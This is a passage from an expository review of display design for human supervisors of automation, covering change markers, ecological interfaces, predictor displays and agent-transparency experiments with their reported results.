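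On a grid, frequency corresponds to the robot's speed. In standard models, a bus's deviation from the normal frequency is the rate of change of its phase angle, so operators can work out the frequency from a display of the angle. For example, if the angle drifts by 36 degrees per second, the frequency is off by 0.1 hertz. A frequency meter would spare operators this calculation during an emergency.

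### What the method assumes

The method applies to linear time-invariant systems (the "LTI" in the papers' titles), whose rules never change and whose responses are proportional to their causes. Many systems behave like this near their normal operating point. For instance, the power flowing along a transmission line depends on the sine of the voltage phase angle between its two ends. Treating the power as proportional to the angle overstates it by 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees but by 21 per cent at 60 degrees, and a grid is more likely to approach 60 degrees when it is in trouble.

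The assumption that one set of linear equations describes the system fails when automation changes modes. The tank's drain, for example, opens at 80 per cent only if the pump is running, so the level follows different equations before and after it opens. A designer could run the rank test separately for each mode, but would also need a test for hidden states to check that the operator can tell which mode is active.

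The rank test cannot detect a variable that the designer has left out of the model, such as the motor's temperature.

The 2016 paper also assumes that the automation is correctly designed and will follow the target it receives. As long as it does, the quantities hidden from the operator remain stable. But if the fourth drone's motor fails and it falls behind, the leader's position still looks normal because the leader does not respond to its followers. An operator with the minimal display cannot tell that she has lost a drone. Vinod and colleagues acknowledge that automation may not perform as intended in unusual conditions, but they make the same assumption for those conditions.

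Choosing the fewest items also removes redundant readings that can expose a fault. A second, identical airspeed reading would have no value under the index. Yet the Lion Air captain who flew the night before the crash landed safely partly because he compared his instruments with the first officer's.

Designers can correct part of this by including likely faults in the model, though this works only for faults they have thought of. Suppose the robot's speedometer may be wrong by a constant amount, which becomes another unknown in the state. The speedometer alone now fails the test, because a reading of 2 metres per second could mean a true speed of 1.5 with an error of 0.5. Position alone still passes, even if it also has a constant error, because that error doesn't affect how fast the displayed position changes. Showing both readings would also let the operator work out the speedometer's error.

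The most doubtful assumption is that the user understands the displayed quantities and their higher derivatives. The 2016 paper offers this as an interpretation of situation awareness, so it assumes much of what SAGAT and similar tests are designed to measure. For noisy readings, the paper goes further and models the user as a statistically optimal estimator.

Small errors in position readings make it hard for an operator to judge how a robot's motion is changing. If each reading can be off by 0.1 metres either way, a speed calculated from two readings one second apart can be off by 0.2 metres per second. An acceleration calculated from three readings at the same interval can be off by 0.4 metres per second squared, so a robot that is slowing by 0.2 metres per second squared might seem to be speeding up. The operator could watch for longer to average out the errors, but that would leave her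 less time to act.

As with the tests for hidden states, the designer learns more from a failure than from a pass. In practice, she should probably start with the task variables and use the index to look for gaps, not to justify removing a speedometer because speed can be inferred from position.

### Evidence from users and later work

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people supervise a system with a display chosen by the user information index. A collaborative project listed on Grantome, a website of research grants, planned to design interfaces with observability methods and validate them. It also planned to cover mixed systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete modes, to detect faults by estimating the current mode, and to work out which information each display mode should contain. The 2016 paper lists mixed systems and interfaces that use more than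 one sense as future work. Oishi and her collaborators had already analysed existing interfaces for mixed systems, including aircraft flight management systems, but designing an interface requires searching through many candidates instead of checking one.

There is some indirect experimental evidence that simpler displays help. In *Improving Operator Situational Awareness with Wide Area Geographic Data View Displays*, Rantanen, Hochberg and colleagues (2015) tested three less cluttered maps of a power grid. Two of them seemed to reduce workload and task time compared with a map that joined substations with straight lines. The researchers called the results "somewhat inconclusive" because the participants were inexperienced, the task was simple and the eye tracker had limitations. Removing clutter from a map is also different from removing a reading that an operator could calculate.

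PNNL, an American national laboratory, develops displays for grid operators. It says that power utilities and the Department of Energy want proof that new displays are useful before installing them, since each one may add to the operator's workload.

An experiment could test the assumption that people can infer derivatives, such as speed, from a position reading. One group would drive the robot with only a position reading, and another would have both position and speed. The two displays are equally informative according to the index, so if the second group keeps the robot above its minimum speed more reliably, the index overstates how much information people extract from position alone. The experimenter could then vary the noise and the time available to find out when a position reading stops being an adequate substitute for a speed reading.

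## Displays of past changes, constraints and future states

A speed reading saves an operator from working out a robot's speed from a series of positions. Similarly, event histories and change markers save her from comparing the screen with her memory of how it looked before. Ecological interfaces show the physical constraints that link one reading to another, so she has less to infer. Trend lines and predictor displays reduce the forecasting she has to do.

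### Finding out what changed

A supervisor who returns to her screen after two minutes sees only the current state. To find out what has changed, she has to remember the old readings and compare them with the new ones. On a radar screen, where the symbols look alike and have all moved, she must also work out which symbol is the aircraft she was watching.

People are bad at noticing changes on a display, and they overestimate how good they are. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people monitoring a simulated airspace without any aid missed as many as 48 per cent of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. Even when they watched without a break, they missed 30 per cent. People did worse with instant replay than with no tool at all. They still had to spot the changes themselves, at high speed, and they could not watch the live picture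 during the replay.

Having the computer detect the changes, then mark them on the main display or list them beside it, works better. St. John and Smallman's tool, CHEX (short for "Change History EXplicit"), is a table next to the radar screen. Each row gives the time of a change, the aircraft and a short description. The user can sort the rows and select one to circle its aircraft on the radar. Circling every changed aircraft instead shows where something changed, but not when or how much it matters. In one comparison, people who had these circles instead of CHEX took 29 per cent longer to find the critical changes.

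### Arrows for a returning supervisor

Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested change markers on a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the propellers and thrusters of a ship or drilling platform to hold it in place. The supervisor has little to do while the automation works, but must act quickly if the vessel starts to drift.

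Twenty-two students learned to monitor nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. Each scenario lasted about five minutes and ended with an alarm, when the students chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". The right choice depended on how many readings had crossed a limit or changed abnormally. In half of the scenarios, the students spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. Large arrows also appeared in half of the scenarios, and remained beside readings that had risen or fallen significantly. Every student worked under all four combinations, with and without the unrelated task and with and without the arrows.

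| | Correct responses | Time taken, if correct | Rated effort (0 to 150) | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 | 64% |
| Watching, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 | 64% |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 | 59% |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 | 65% |

With the arrows, interrupted students were almost as accurate as students who had watched throughout. The arrows improved speed much less, with a gain of 2.5 seconds that is significant only on a one-sided test. Interrupted students with arrows still took about nine seconds longer than students who had been watching. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows helped people find changes but not remember what they had been doing. A simpler explanation may be that students who had watched the readings could start working out their answer before the alarm sounded.

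The gain in awareness is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy because it was measured with SART, the self-rating questionnaire. The arrows did not help students who were watching throughout. Their accuracy fell by ten points, which could be due to chance, and some complained that the arrows distracted them. The abstract also reports that the arrows raised these students' workload, but the difference was only three points out of 150, and the paper reports no separate test of it.

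A change marker can also mislead, because a reading can be dangerous without changing. In the scenario that van der Kleij and colleagues use to illustrate the arrows, the wave height and the ship's roll were beyond their limits but had been steady from the start, so only the position error had an arrow. The correct response was "Detach", the most drastic of the six, but a student who counted only the reading with an arrow would have chosen "Monitor", the second mildest.

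The arrows could also miss slow changes, because they responded to changes over the previous five seconds. If an arrow required a movement of 2 metres in that time, a vessel drifting by 0.1 metres every five seconds would move 2.4 metres during a two-minute interruption without triggering it. Comparing each reading with its value when the supervisor looked away would catch the drift, provided the system has a record of when that was.

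### A list that overloaded its users

An event history contains more information than an arrow but takes longer to read. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a test of the CHEX table with people doing other tasks at the same time. Fifty-one students, 25 of whom had the table, defended a simulated warship. They classified aircraft, judged how urgent each threat was, launched missiles, and had to notice when a harmless aircraft turned hostile.

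Students with the table missed 14.9 per cent of the critical changes and students without it missed 13.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But students with the table more often looked at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, and still failed to respond. They also rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3, and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship.

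The table listed every change. Each four-minute scenario had 33 changes, about one every seven seconds, and only eight were critical. The students rarely looked at the table, so it probably interfered more by dividing their attention than by taking up their time. In a second experiment with the same simulator, 39 other students only had to detect changes, and the table did help them.

These results suggest showing past changes when a supervisor returns from another task and hiding them otherwise. Van der Kleij and colleagues propose that the system could switch the display automatically, perhaps by detecting the rapid scanning of someone trying to catch up. The interface would then have modes, and a supervisor who saw no arrow would need to know whether nothing had changed or the arrows were off. The Lion Air pilots faced the same ambiguity when no "AOA DISAGREE" message appeared. A button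 marked "show changes since I left" would avoid this problem, but the supervisor would have to remember to press it.

### Drawing the physical constraints

Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design to show how one reading affects another, which lists of changes don't do. They intended it mainly for unforeseen events, which no procedure covers but which still follow the laws of physics. The designer works out which constraints govern the process and draws them, so that operators can see when something violates them.

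Designers find the constraints using Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels. Vicente's best-known test case is a simulation of two pumps that supply water to two heated reservoirs.

| Level | In the two-reservoir simulation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet the demand for water from each reservoir and keep it at its target temperature |
| Physical laws | Conservation of mass and energy |
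| Functions | Moving, storing and heating water |
| Equipment | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs |

Rasmussen's full scheme has a fifth level, which describes the equipment's location and appearance. Readers can move up the table to see why something is there and down to see how it works. For example, a heater runs to add energy, which keeps the water at the target temperature. Conventional control room displays are often mimic diagrams, which draw the pipes and tanks with a reading beside each. These cover the equipment well, but the operator has to work out the physical laws in her head.

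The hierarchy determines what to show. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* explains that designers decide how to show it with another of Rasmussen's schemes, which distinguishes skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. An operator using skill responds directly to what she sees. An operator using rules matches a sign to a learned response, and one using knowledge reasons from how the system works. Because reasoning is slow and prone to error, the designer looks for a graphic that lets the operator see the answer.

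Conservation of mass is a simple case. If Fᵢ is the flow into a reservoir and Fₒ the flow out, the volume V changes at the rate

dV/dt = Fᵢ − Fₒ

The graphic shows inflow as a bar at the top of the reservoir and outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. When more water enters than leaves, the line leans, and the further it leans, the faster the level should rise.

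In the leaking tank example, the controller hides the leak by letting in more water. The mass-balance graphic shows an inflow of 7 litres a second and an outflow of 5, so the line leans, but the level does not move, which leaves 2 litres a second unaccounted for. The operator can see this even if she has never heard of such a fault, because she only needs to notice that the line and the level do not match.

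Energy works the same way. If the inflow is at temperature Tᵢ and a heater adds power Q, the water settles at

T = Tᵢ + Q / (cFᵢ)

where c is the energy needed to warm a litre of water by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules. Heating 5 litres a second from 10 to 40 °C takes about 627 kilowatts. If demand rises to 6 litres a second and the heater stays the same, the water will cool to 35 °C. Keeping it at 40 would take 752 kilowatts. An operator who can see that the heater stops at 700 knows that the target is out of reach, whatever the controller does.

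Designers still use such balances. *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) describes an interface for a simulated system that had to keep radiation within limits. Its gauges and bars show the supply of cooling water, the demand for it and the difference between them.

An ecological interface depends on accurate sensors. An inflow meter that reads 7 when the true flow is 5 produces the same picture as the leak, so the graphic shows that something is wrong but not whether the fault is in the tank or the meter. The same faulty meter would put one wrong number on a mimic diagram, but on an ecological display it would also distort the shape of the graphic. No instrument measures a reservoir's energy balance directly, so the computer calculates it from about six readings. If each is correct 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all six are correct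 only 94 per cent of the time.

The laws of physics also do not include the rules that engineers have given the automation. An operator can use conservation of mass to predict how the level will change once the drain opens, but not to predict that the controller will open the drain when the level reaches 80 per cent if the pump is running. A supervisor needs to know both, so an ecological display for an automated plant should also show the conditions under which the automation acts.

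### Tests in a nuclear control room

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the approach with professionals. Six licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of their own type of plant, a boiling water reactor. Each crew used three sets of displays for the turbine side:

- **Traditional:** computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
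- **Advanced:** the same mimic diagrams with some added graphics and small trend charts.
- **Ecological:** displays based on the physical constraints. Lau and Jamieson, in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, and Kwok and Burns describe parts of the design.

With each set, a crew faced one familiar event, which the plant's procedures covered, and one unanticipated event, which the procedures did not cover. In every scenario, the fault developed for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, and the crew then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with it. Experts wrote down the best course of action in advance, and an observer gave the turbine operator up to three points for each step. The analysis adjusted these scores for how difficult the operators had found the work.

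| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar event | Little difference between displays | Little difference |
| Unanticipated event | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference |

The pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. It makes sense for familiar events, because a procedure already directs the operator to the readings that matter. For unanticipated events, the theory predicted an advantage after the alarm too, but Lau and colleagues did not find one. All three conditions had the same alarm displays, which may have guided crews towards the problem whichever process display they used.

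Each combination of display, event and phase had only six scores, so one unusual crew could have changed the result. The observer presumably also knew which displays the crew was using. However, the advantage appeared in the situation for which Rasmussen and Vicente developed the method, and it appeared before an alarm, when an operator has the most time to prevent an accident.

Catherine Burns led a separate analysis of situation awareness in the same experiment. The ecological displays improved awareness only in events that the procedures did not cover. Her team recommended adding displays built around the procedures for familiar events. Kwok's *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, apparently about the same crews, reports only that their awareness was comparable with ecological and traditional displays, but an overall comparison could easily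 hide a difference in half of the scenarios.

*Integrated System Design* lists experiments outside the nuclear industry that showed the value of ecological interfaces for process control, neonatal intensive care, aviation and military command. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* summarises an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which drivers judged situations more accurately and confidently with an ecological display than with a conventional one. With the ecological display, they also understood the situation faster when they could look only briefly.

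### Trend lines, predictors and previews

A supervisor can use a balance graphic to see which way a level is heading. Displays of future states go further and show where it will be. The simplest is a trend line, which extends the current rate of change:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h·ẋ(t)

Here x is the current reading, ẋ is how fast it is changing, and h is how far ahead in time the line extends. A predictor display replaces the straight line with a model's prediction. The computer takes the current state from the sensors, assumes future control inputs, runs the model forward much faster than real time, and draws the result. It updates the prediction continually as the situation changes. A preview shows the automation's next command or mode change instead of its effect on the process.

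In this example, the tank is 76 per cent full with the pump running, and the level is rising by two percentage points a minute. When it reaches 80 per cent, the drain will open and the level will fall by three points a minute.

| Display | What it shows | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 88% in six minutes | The level and its rate of change |
| Predictor | A rise to 80% in two minutes, then a fall to 68% by the sixth | A model of the tank, the drain rule and the state of the pump |
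| Preview | "Drain opens in 2 minutes" | The drain rule, the state of the pump and the time until the level reaches 80% |

The trend line doesn't account for the drain, so an operator who doesn't know about the drain may be more likely to predict the wrong level after seeing it. The predictor is right because it includes the drain's effect. It could also draw a second curve showing what would happen if she closed the inlet now, so that she can compare the alternatives before acting.

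The predictor can be wrong without looking wrong. Suppose the pump has stopped, but the model assumes that it is still running. The screen still shows the level peaking at 80 per cent and falling to 68, while the tank is on course to overflow in 12 minutes. For the first two minutes the level follows the predicted curve exactly, because the drain would have been shut anyway. At three minutes the tank is at 82 per cent instead of the predicted 77. An operator who has seen the level match the curve for two minutes, and on every earlier shift, has little reason to check the pump light.

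One safeguard is to leave the old prediction on the screen beside the actual level, so that the operator can see them diverge. This gives her nine minutes in this case, but it would be useless if the tank overflowed soon after passing 80 per cent. It is safer for the model to take the pump's state from a sensor than to assume it. The preview would be wrong for the same reason as the predictor, but it would at least show her which event to look for.

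Small errors also grow with the length of the forecast. If the acceleration used by a ship's predictor is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the predicted position will be off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. Designers should therefore base the length of the forecast on how long the supervisor needs to respond, and not extend the predicted path further than the model can predict reliably.

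### Feeling the automation's command

Operators can also anticipate a machine's movement from the command that precedes it. A person steering by hand knows the commands because she makes them, but a supervisor usually sees only the result. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested whether supervisors could use a copy of the command, and whether feeling it helps more than seeing it.

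Their reasoning starts from a simple model of someone chasing a moving target with a cursor. The further the cursor is from the target, the harder she pushes:

u = K(r − y)

Here u is the command, r the position of the target, y the position of the cursor, and K how strongly she responds. An observer who knows the command can turn this round and work out which position she is aiming for:

r = y + u/K

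If K is 4.3, the cursor is at 10 and the command is 8.6, then the target is at 12. Without knowing the command, the observer's best guess is that the target is at 10, where the cursor already is. In a simulation that also included a human reaction delay, using the command reduced the typical error by about 30 per cent.

In the experiment, ten participants trained by steering a cursor themselves, then watched it move among three coloured targets. The cursor and targets all moved unpredictably. An experimenter, hidden behind a barrier and standing in for the automation, used a sliding handle to make the cursor follow one target, switching targets every few seconds. The participants pressed a key to show which target they thought the cursor was following. In one condition, they got no copy of the experimenter's command. In another, they could see a second handle in front of them that moved with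 the experimenter's, and in the third, they rested a hand on it.

| Copy of the command | Time spent on the correct target | Average delay after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

Only the difference in accuracy between feeling and seeing the command was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that feeling the command is better than having no copy of it. It does suggest that giving operators one more thing to look at is a poor way to present the command. Participants said they ignored the visible handle or found it distracting, but that the one they could feel made them more confident.

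The comparison with no copy may understate the moving handle's benefit. Linking the two handles made the experimenter's heavier, so the experimenter followed the targets less accurately. The participants' performance depended strongly on the experimenter's, with a correlation of 0.87. Gilbert and colleagues expect a larger benefit once a motor replaces the experimenter.

In this task, the command set the speed of the cursor, so a perfect observer could have read it from the screen. The handle added almost no information, as measured by the user information index. If feeling the command helps, it is because people find a push on the hand easier to interpret than the speed of a cursor.

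Any benefit may also depend on the automation moving as a person would. The participants had practised the same task and were feeling another human's movements. An automatic controller might make rapid small corrections that a person could not interpret by touch, and a manager of software agents has no physical control to feel. The idea is easier to apply to cars, ships and aircraft, where a wheel, lever or stick can move with the automation's commands. But the Asiana captain would have learned little this way, because in HOLD the thrust levers stayed where he had put them.

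### Clutter and learning time

All these displays have to share one screen and one operator's attention. St. John and Smallman rated a dozen ways of reporting changes by how much they reveal at once and how much they clutter the main picture. Most reveal more only by adding clutter. Pop-up windows do badly on both because they cover part of the picture and the operator still has to open them to find out what happened. A table at the side leaves the picture clear, but the operator has to look away from the picture and select a row.

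These ratings are the designers' own judgements, but an experiment supports the idea that the best compromise depends on the task. People returning from interruptions while supervising a simulated mission did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones were available on request than when all messages were available only on request. Clutter is less of a problem when an operator's only task for the moment is to catch up.

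The 2025 cooling-water interface shows the balance and an overview of the key variables on a main screen, and puts the detailed controls on four other screens. This keeps the overview readable, but switching screens takes time and hides the previous screen.

New displays also take time to learn. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an ecological display for anaesthetists that did worse than the standard monitor in its first test. Everyone recognised a patient who was losing blood when using the standard monitor, but three participants did not when they had the ecological display. Eight participants stopped using the standard monitor altogether when given the new display, so they relied on one they had barely learned to read. The designers interviewed anaesthetists, removed elements that eye tracking showed people ignored, such as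 temperature, and rearranged the rest.

The nuclear operators had about seven hours of training before their first scenario, whereas they had used something like the traditional displays throughout their careers. Kwok expects their awareness to improve with more practice. If so, the experiment understates what the ecological displays can do. But operators may also attend more closely to a display because it is new. A plant could test the same crews again after a year to find out.

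Daily use would help operators learn the balance graphics, since they would read the same ones on quiet shifts as in an emergency. But it would not teach them what the graphics look like when a sensor fails or a prediction goes wrong. They would have to see those cases in a simulator, where the instructor can stop a pump, leave the predicted curve on the screen, and measure how long they keep trusting it.

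## Showing the automation's plans, reasons and uncertainty

Predictor displays work for a tank because a few equations and rules determine its level. Planning software, which compares several options and recommends one, is harder to follow. A supervisor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell what the software took into account or left out. Transparent interfaces, which show the automation's reasoning, can provide this information. In most experiments, they help people use automation more accurately, though much of the gain comes from accepting more of its good advice and less from rejecting bad advice.

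### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that many later experiments use. They were writing for the US Army about agents, meaning robots or programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. The model sorts what an interface can show about an agent into three levels:

- **Level 1:** what the agent is doing, its goal, and what it intends or proposes to do.
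- **Level 2:** why, including the limits and opportunities it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Chen's levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what the screen shows rather than what the operator knows. Displaying the automation's reasons therefore does not guarantee that the operator understands them. Each of Endsley's levels also builds on the one before, whereas a designer can leave out one of Chen's. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who has to decide quickly may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

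Transparency should produce calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the automation performs. If an agent is unreliable, a good interface will reveal this and the operator will trust it less.

### One recommendation at each level

Suppose a supervisor wants pictures of a bridge at 10:00. She has two drones, and a planning agent recommends the one that is further away. The screen might look like this:

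| Level | What the screen adds | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Send drone 2 by the northern route." A map shows the drone and a dashed line for its route. Fuel: 70%. | Perception |
| 2 | "Drone 1 is closer but has no thermal camera. The 08:00 weather report gives fog at the bridge. The southern route crosses a no-fly zone." | Comprehension |
| 3 | "Arrives in 11 to 15 minutes. Returns with 25 to 35% of its fuel. The weather report is two hours old, so the fog may have changed." | Projection |

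A patrol has just told the supervisor by radio that the fog has lifted. The agent reasoned correctly from the information it had, but that information is out of date. If the supervisor's screen shows only level 1, she has no reason to connect the patrol's message with the choice of drone. At level 2, she can see that the recommendation depends on the fog, so she can send the closer drone instead.

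The screen can show this information graphically instead of as text. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which icons are larger for vehicles that can arrive sooner and more opaque for vehicles that suit the mission better. Drone 1 would appear as a large, faint icon, so the supervisor could see at a glance why the agent had passed over it.

A designer could fill in all three levels and still omit an important rule. This screen, for example, doesn't show what drone 2 will do if it loses radio contact. Another design by Kilgore and Voshell marks where the vehicle lost contact, where it was heading, where its program will send it until contact returns, and where it will go after that. If the supervisor also saw the rule before takeoff, she could choose a route on which losing contact would do little harm.

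Chen and her collaborators later extended the model to information flowing in both directions in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). An agent's plan may depend on what it has inferred about the people it works with. They therefore designed one interface, for a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, to show the robot's estimate of what the squad was doing. A soldier who saw "squad resting" while the squad was under fire would know that the robot's next move might be wrong. The paper also proposes letting people correct such errors or change the agent's priorities.

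### Showing uncertainty

A single estimate of arrival time can hide the risk of a delay. If a supervisor needs pictures from a drone within 14 minutes, an estimate of 13 minutes looks good enough, but a range of 11 to 15 minutes shows that the drone may be late.

People also misjudge probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They recommend showing ranges rather than numerical probabilities, using graphics rather than numbers, and training people who will have to interpret extreme values.

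They also advise military designers to present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. This advice is harder to apply than it looks, because "90 per cent chance of success" and "10 per cent chance of failure" are the same forecast, and a designer who picks one to influence the operator's choice is doing more than informing her. Showing both would be more neutral but would give her more to read.

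Some of the best evidence for graphics comes from air traffic control. Chen and colleagues cite work by Bass and others in which people judged aircraft conflicts with help from automation. Colours and symbols that showed how much an aircraft's speed and heading might vary helped people more than a single probability did, even when the display also explained the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

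An interface can also rate the information behind a recommendation. Rovira and colleagues coloured each source green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which could fall with age or bad conditions. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people who had these ratings than among people who didn't. If the weather report on the drone screen were yellow, the supervisor would know to check it, which they couldn't learn from an overall figure of "80 per cent confident".

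### Experiments with robots and unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Participants saw only the basic plan in eight missions, the plan with reasons in another eight, and the plan with reasons and projections, including uncertainty, in the last eight. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

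Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response times did not increase. Participants were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had all three levels. But each participant saw only three incorrect recommendations at each level, so a single lucky or careless choice could change a participant's rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

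Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a modified interface and separated uncertainty from other predictions. People again did best with the most information, including uncertainty, and again reported no extra workload, but unlike in the first study, they took longer to respond.

Selkowitz and colleagues tested four versions of the display for the supply-carrying robot. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and answered SAGAT-style questions about it. Everyone used all four versions:

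| Display | Added information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state and goal | Baseline |
| 2 | Main reason for the robot's action | Less comprehension and projection than with display 3 |
| 3 | Predicted resources and arrival time | Best-supported version overall |
| 4 | Uncertainty | No further improvement |

Comprehension improved when the experimenters added predictions, even though displays 2 and 3 gave the same reason. One explanation is that a prediction can make a reason easier to understand. For example, "saving fuel" is clearer beside a forecast that the robot will arrive with almost no fuel left. If so, a level of the display can support more than one level of awareness, although the model's layout suggests that each supports only one.

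The improvement in projection also calls for caution, because a participant could answer a question about the robot's future by remembering a forecast from the display. That knowledge is useful, but it does not show that she could have predicted the robot's behaviour in a situation the display didn't cover. The effects were also moderate, and perception did not change.

Showing an agent's uncertainty seems to have little effect on trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies, based on Chen's model, in which people trusted the agents more as transparency increased, but adding uncertainty to the display did not increase trust further. A display of uncertainty should make people trust some recommendations less, so the lack of a further increase is not a failure.

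### When one more detail made things worse

Wright and colleagues studied complacency, in which people stop checking automation because they trust it. Their participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with the help of an agent called RoboLeader, which recommended changes of route. The experimenters gave the agent's reports three levels of detail:

- The recommendation alone.
- The recommendation and a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead".
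- The recommendation, the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not about the proposed one. Giving them a reason reduced complacency and improved their choices without raising workload. When they were also told the age of the information, they performed much as they did with no reason. They reported more trust than those who received only the reason, even though their decisions were worse.

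The researchers suspect that participants found the time hard to interpret. "1 hour" might mean that the fog report is an hour old or that the fog is an hour away. Even someone who reads it correctly has to guess how quickly fog clears. The age of a weather report is useful, but the designer may have to tell the operator what it implies, as in "an hour old, so the fog may have cleared".

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency. These people did no worse than others when RoboLeader gave no reasons. Stated reasons may be most useful to people who have little other information. People who could compare the routes themselves may accept the stated reason instead of doing so.

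### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

An operator can respond correctly to a recommendation by accepting it when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong. An overall score does not distinguish between these, but Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues (2024) measured them separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

The 131 participants, all undergraduates, chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. Which vehicle was better depended on their travel times, their fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and on conditions such as rain along their paths. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the two vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time.

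In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each of the three factors. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it had adjusted the figures for rain and other conditions. If the Recommender had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map. A careful participant could therefore find the Recommender's mistakes. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the Recommender also made a harmless error, so finding a mistake did not always mean the advice was wrong.

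Participants accepted correct advice more often with the more transparent display, and the effect was large. They also decided faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the Recommender more. But they did not reject incorrect advice more often.

The paper reports that participants became better at telling good advice from bad and also more biased towards agreeing. This sounds contradictory, but both results follow from the same change. The two measures come from signal detection theory:

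d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the proportion of good advice that people accept, and F is the proportion of bad advice that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to agree. The following numbers are invented:

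| | Limited display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 56 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Bad advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 71 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| Bias (c) | −0.21 | −0.40 |

Only the first row changed independently, but that change raised d′ by about 40 per cent and nearly doubled the bias. With the transparent display, people make eight more correct decisions in every 100, but they accept bad plans as often as before. That is the more serious error if accepting a bad plan could kill someone and rejecting a good one only causes a delay of a few minutes.

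Other experiments with similar tasks have had mixed results on whether transparency helps people reject bad advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and others found in 2021 that transparency made people worse at it. Gegoff and others found in 2023 that transparency helped when the experimenters had told people the automation was less reliable, but not when people believed it was highly reliable. This suggests that people use the extra information to check the automation only if they expect to find mistakes.

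These experiments offered only two plans, so anyone who rejected the wrong one automatically chose the right one. In real work, an operator can also correctly reject a bad plan and replace it with another bad plan, an outcome that Chen and colleagues list. A supervisor with ten possible routes needs enough information to choose a better route, as well as to see that the recommended one is wrong.

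### Labels for confidence

About half of the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. The experimenters had told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. Tatasciore and colleagues expected a low-confidence label to prompt people to study the reasons more closely, so that the label and the transparent display would work best together.

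The labels brought no overall benefit, with or without the transparent display, although people clearly used them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, took longer and found the work harder.

This strategy gained them little. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so in 100 missions the advice would be right in 45 of the 50 with high confidence and 30 of the 50 with low confidence. Someone who accepted all the advice would make 75 correct decisions, while someone who rejected all the low-confidence advice would make only 65 (45 + 20). The low rating marks 20 of the 25 mistakes, but to benefit from it, a person has to examine all 50 low-confidence cases and work out which 20 are wrong.

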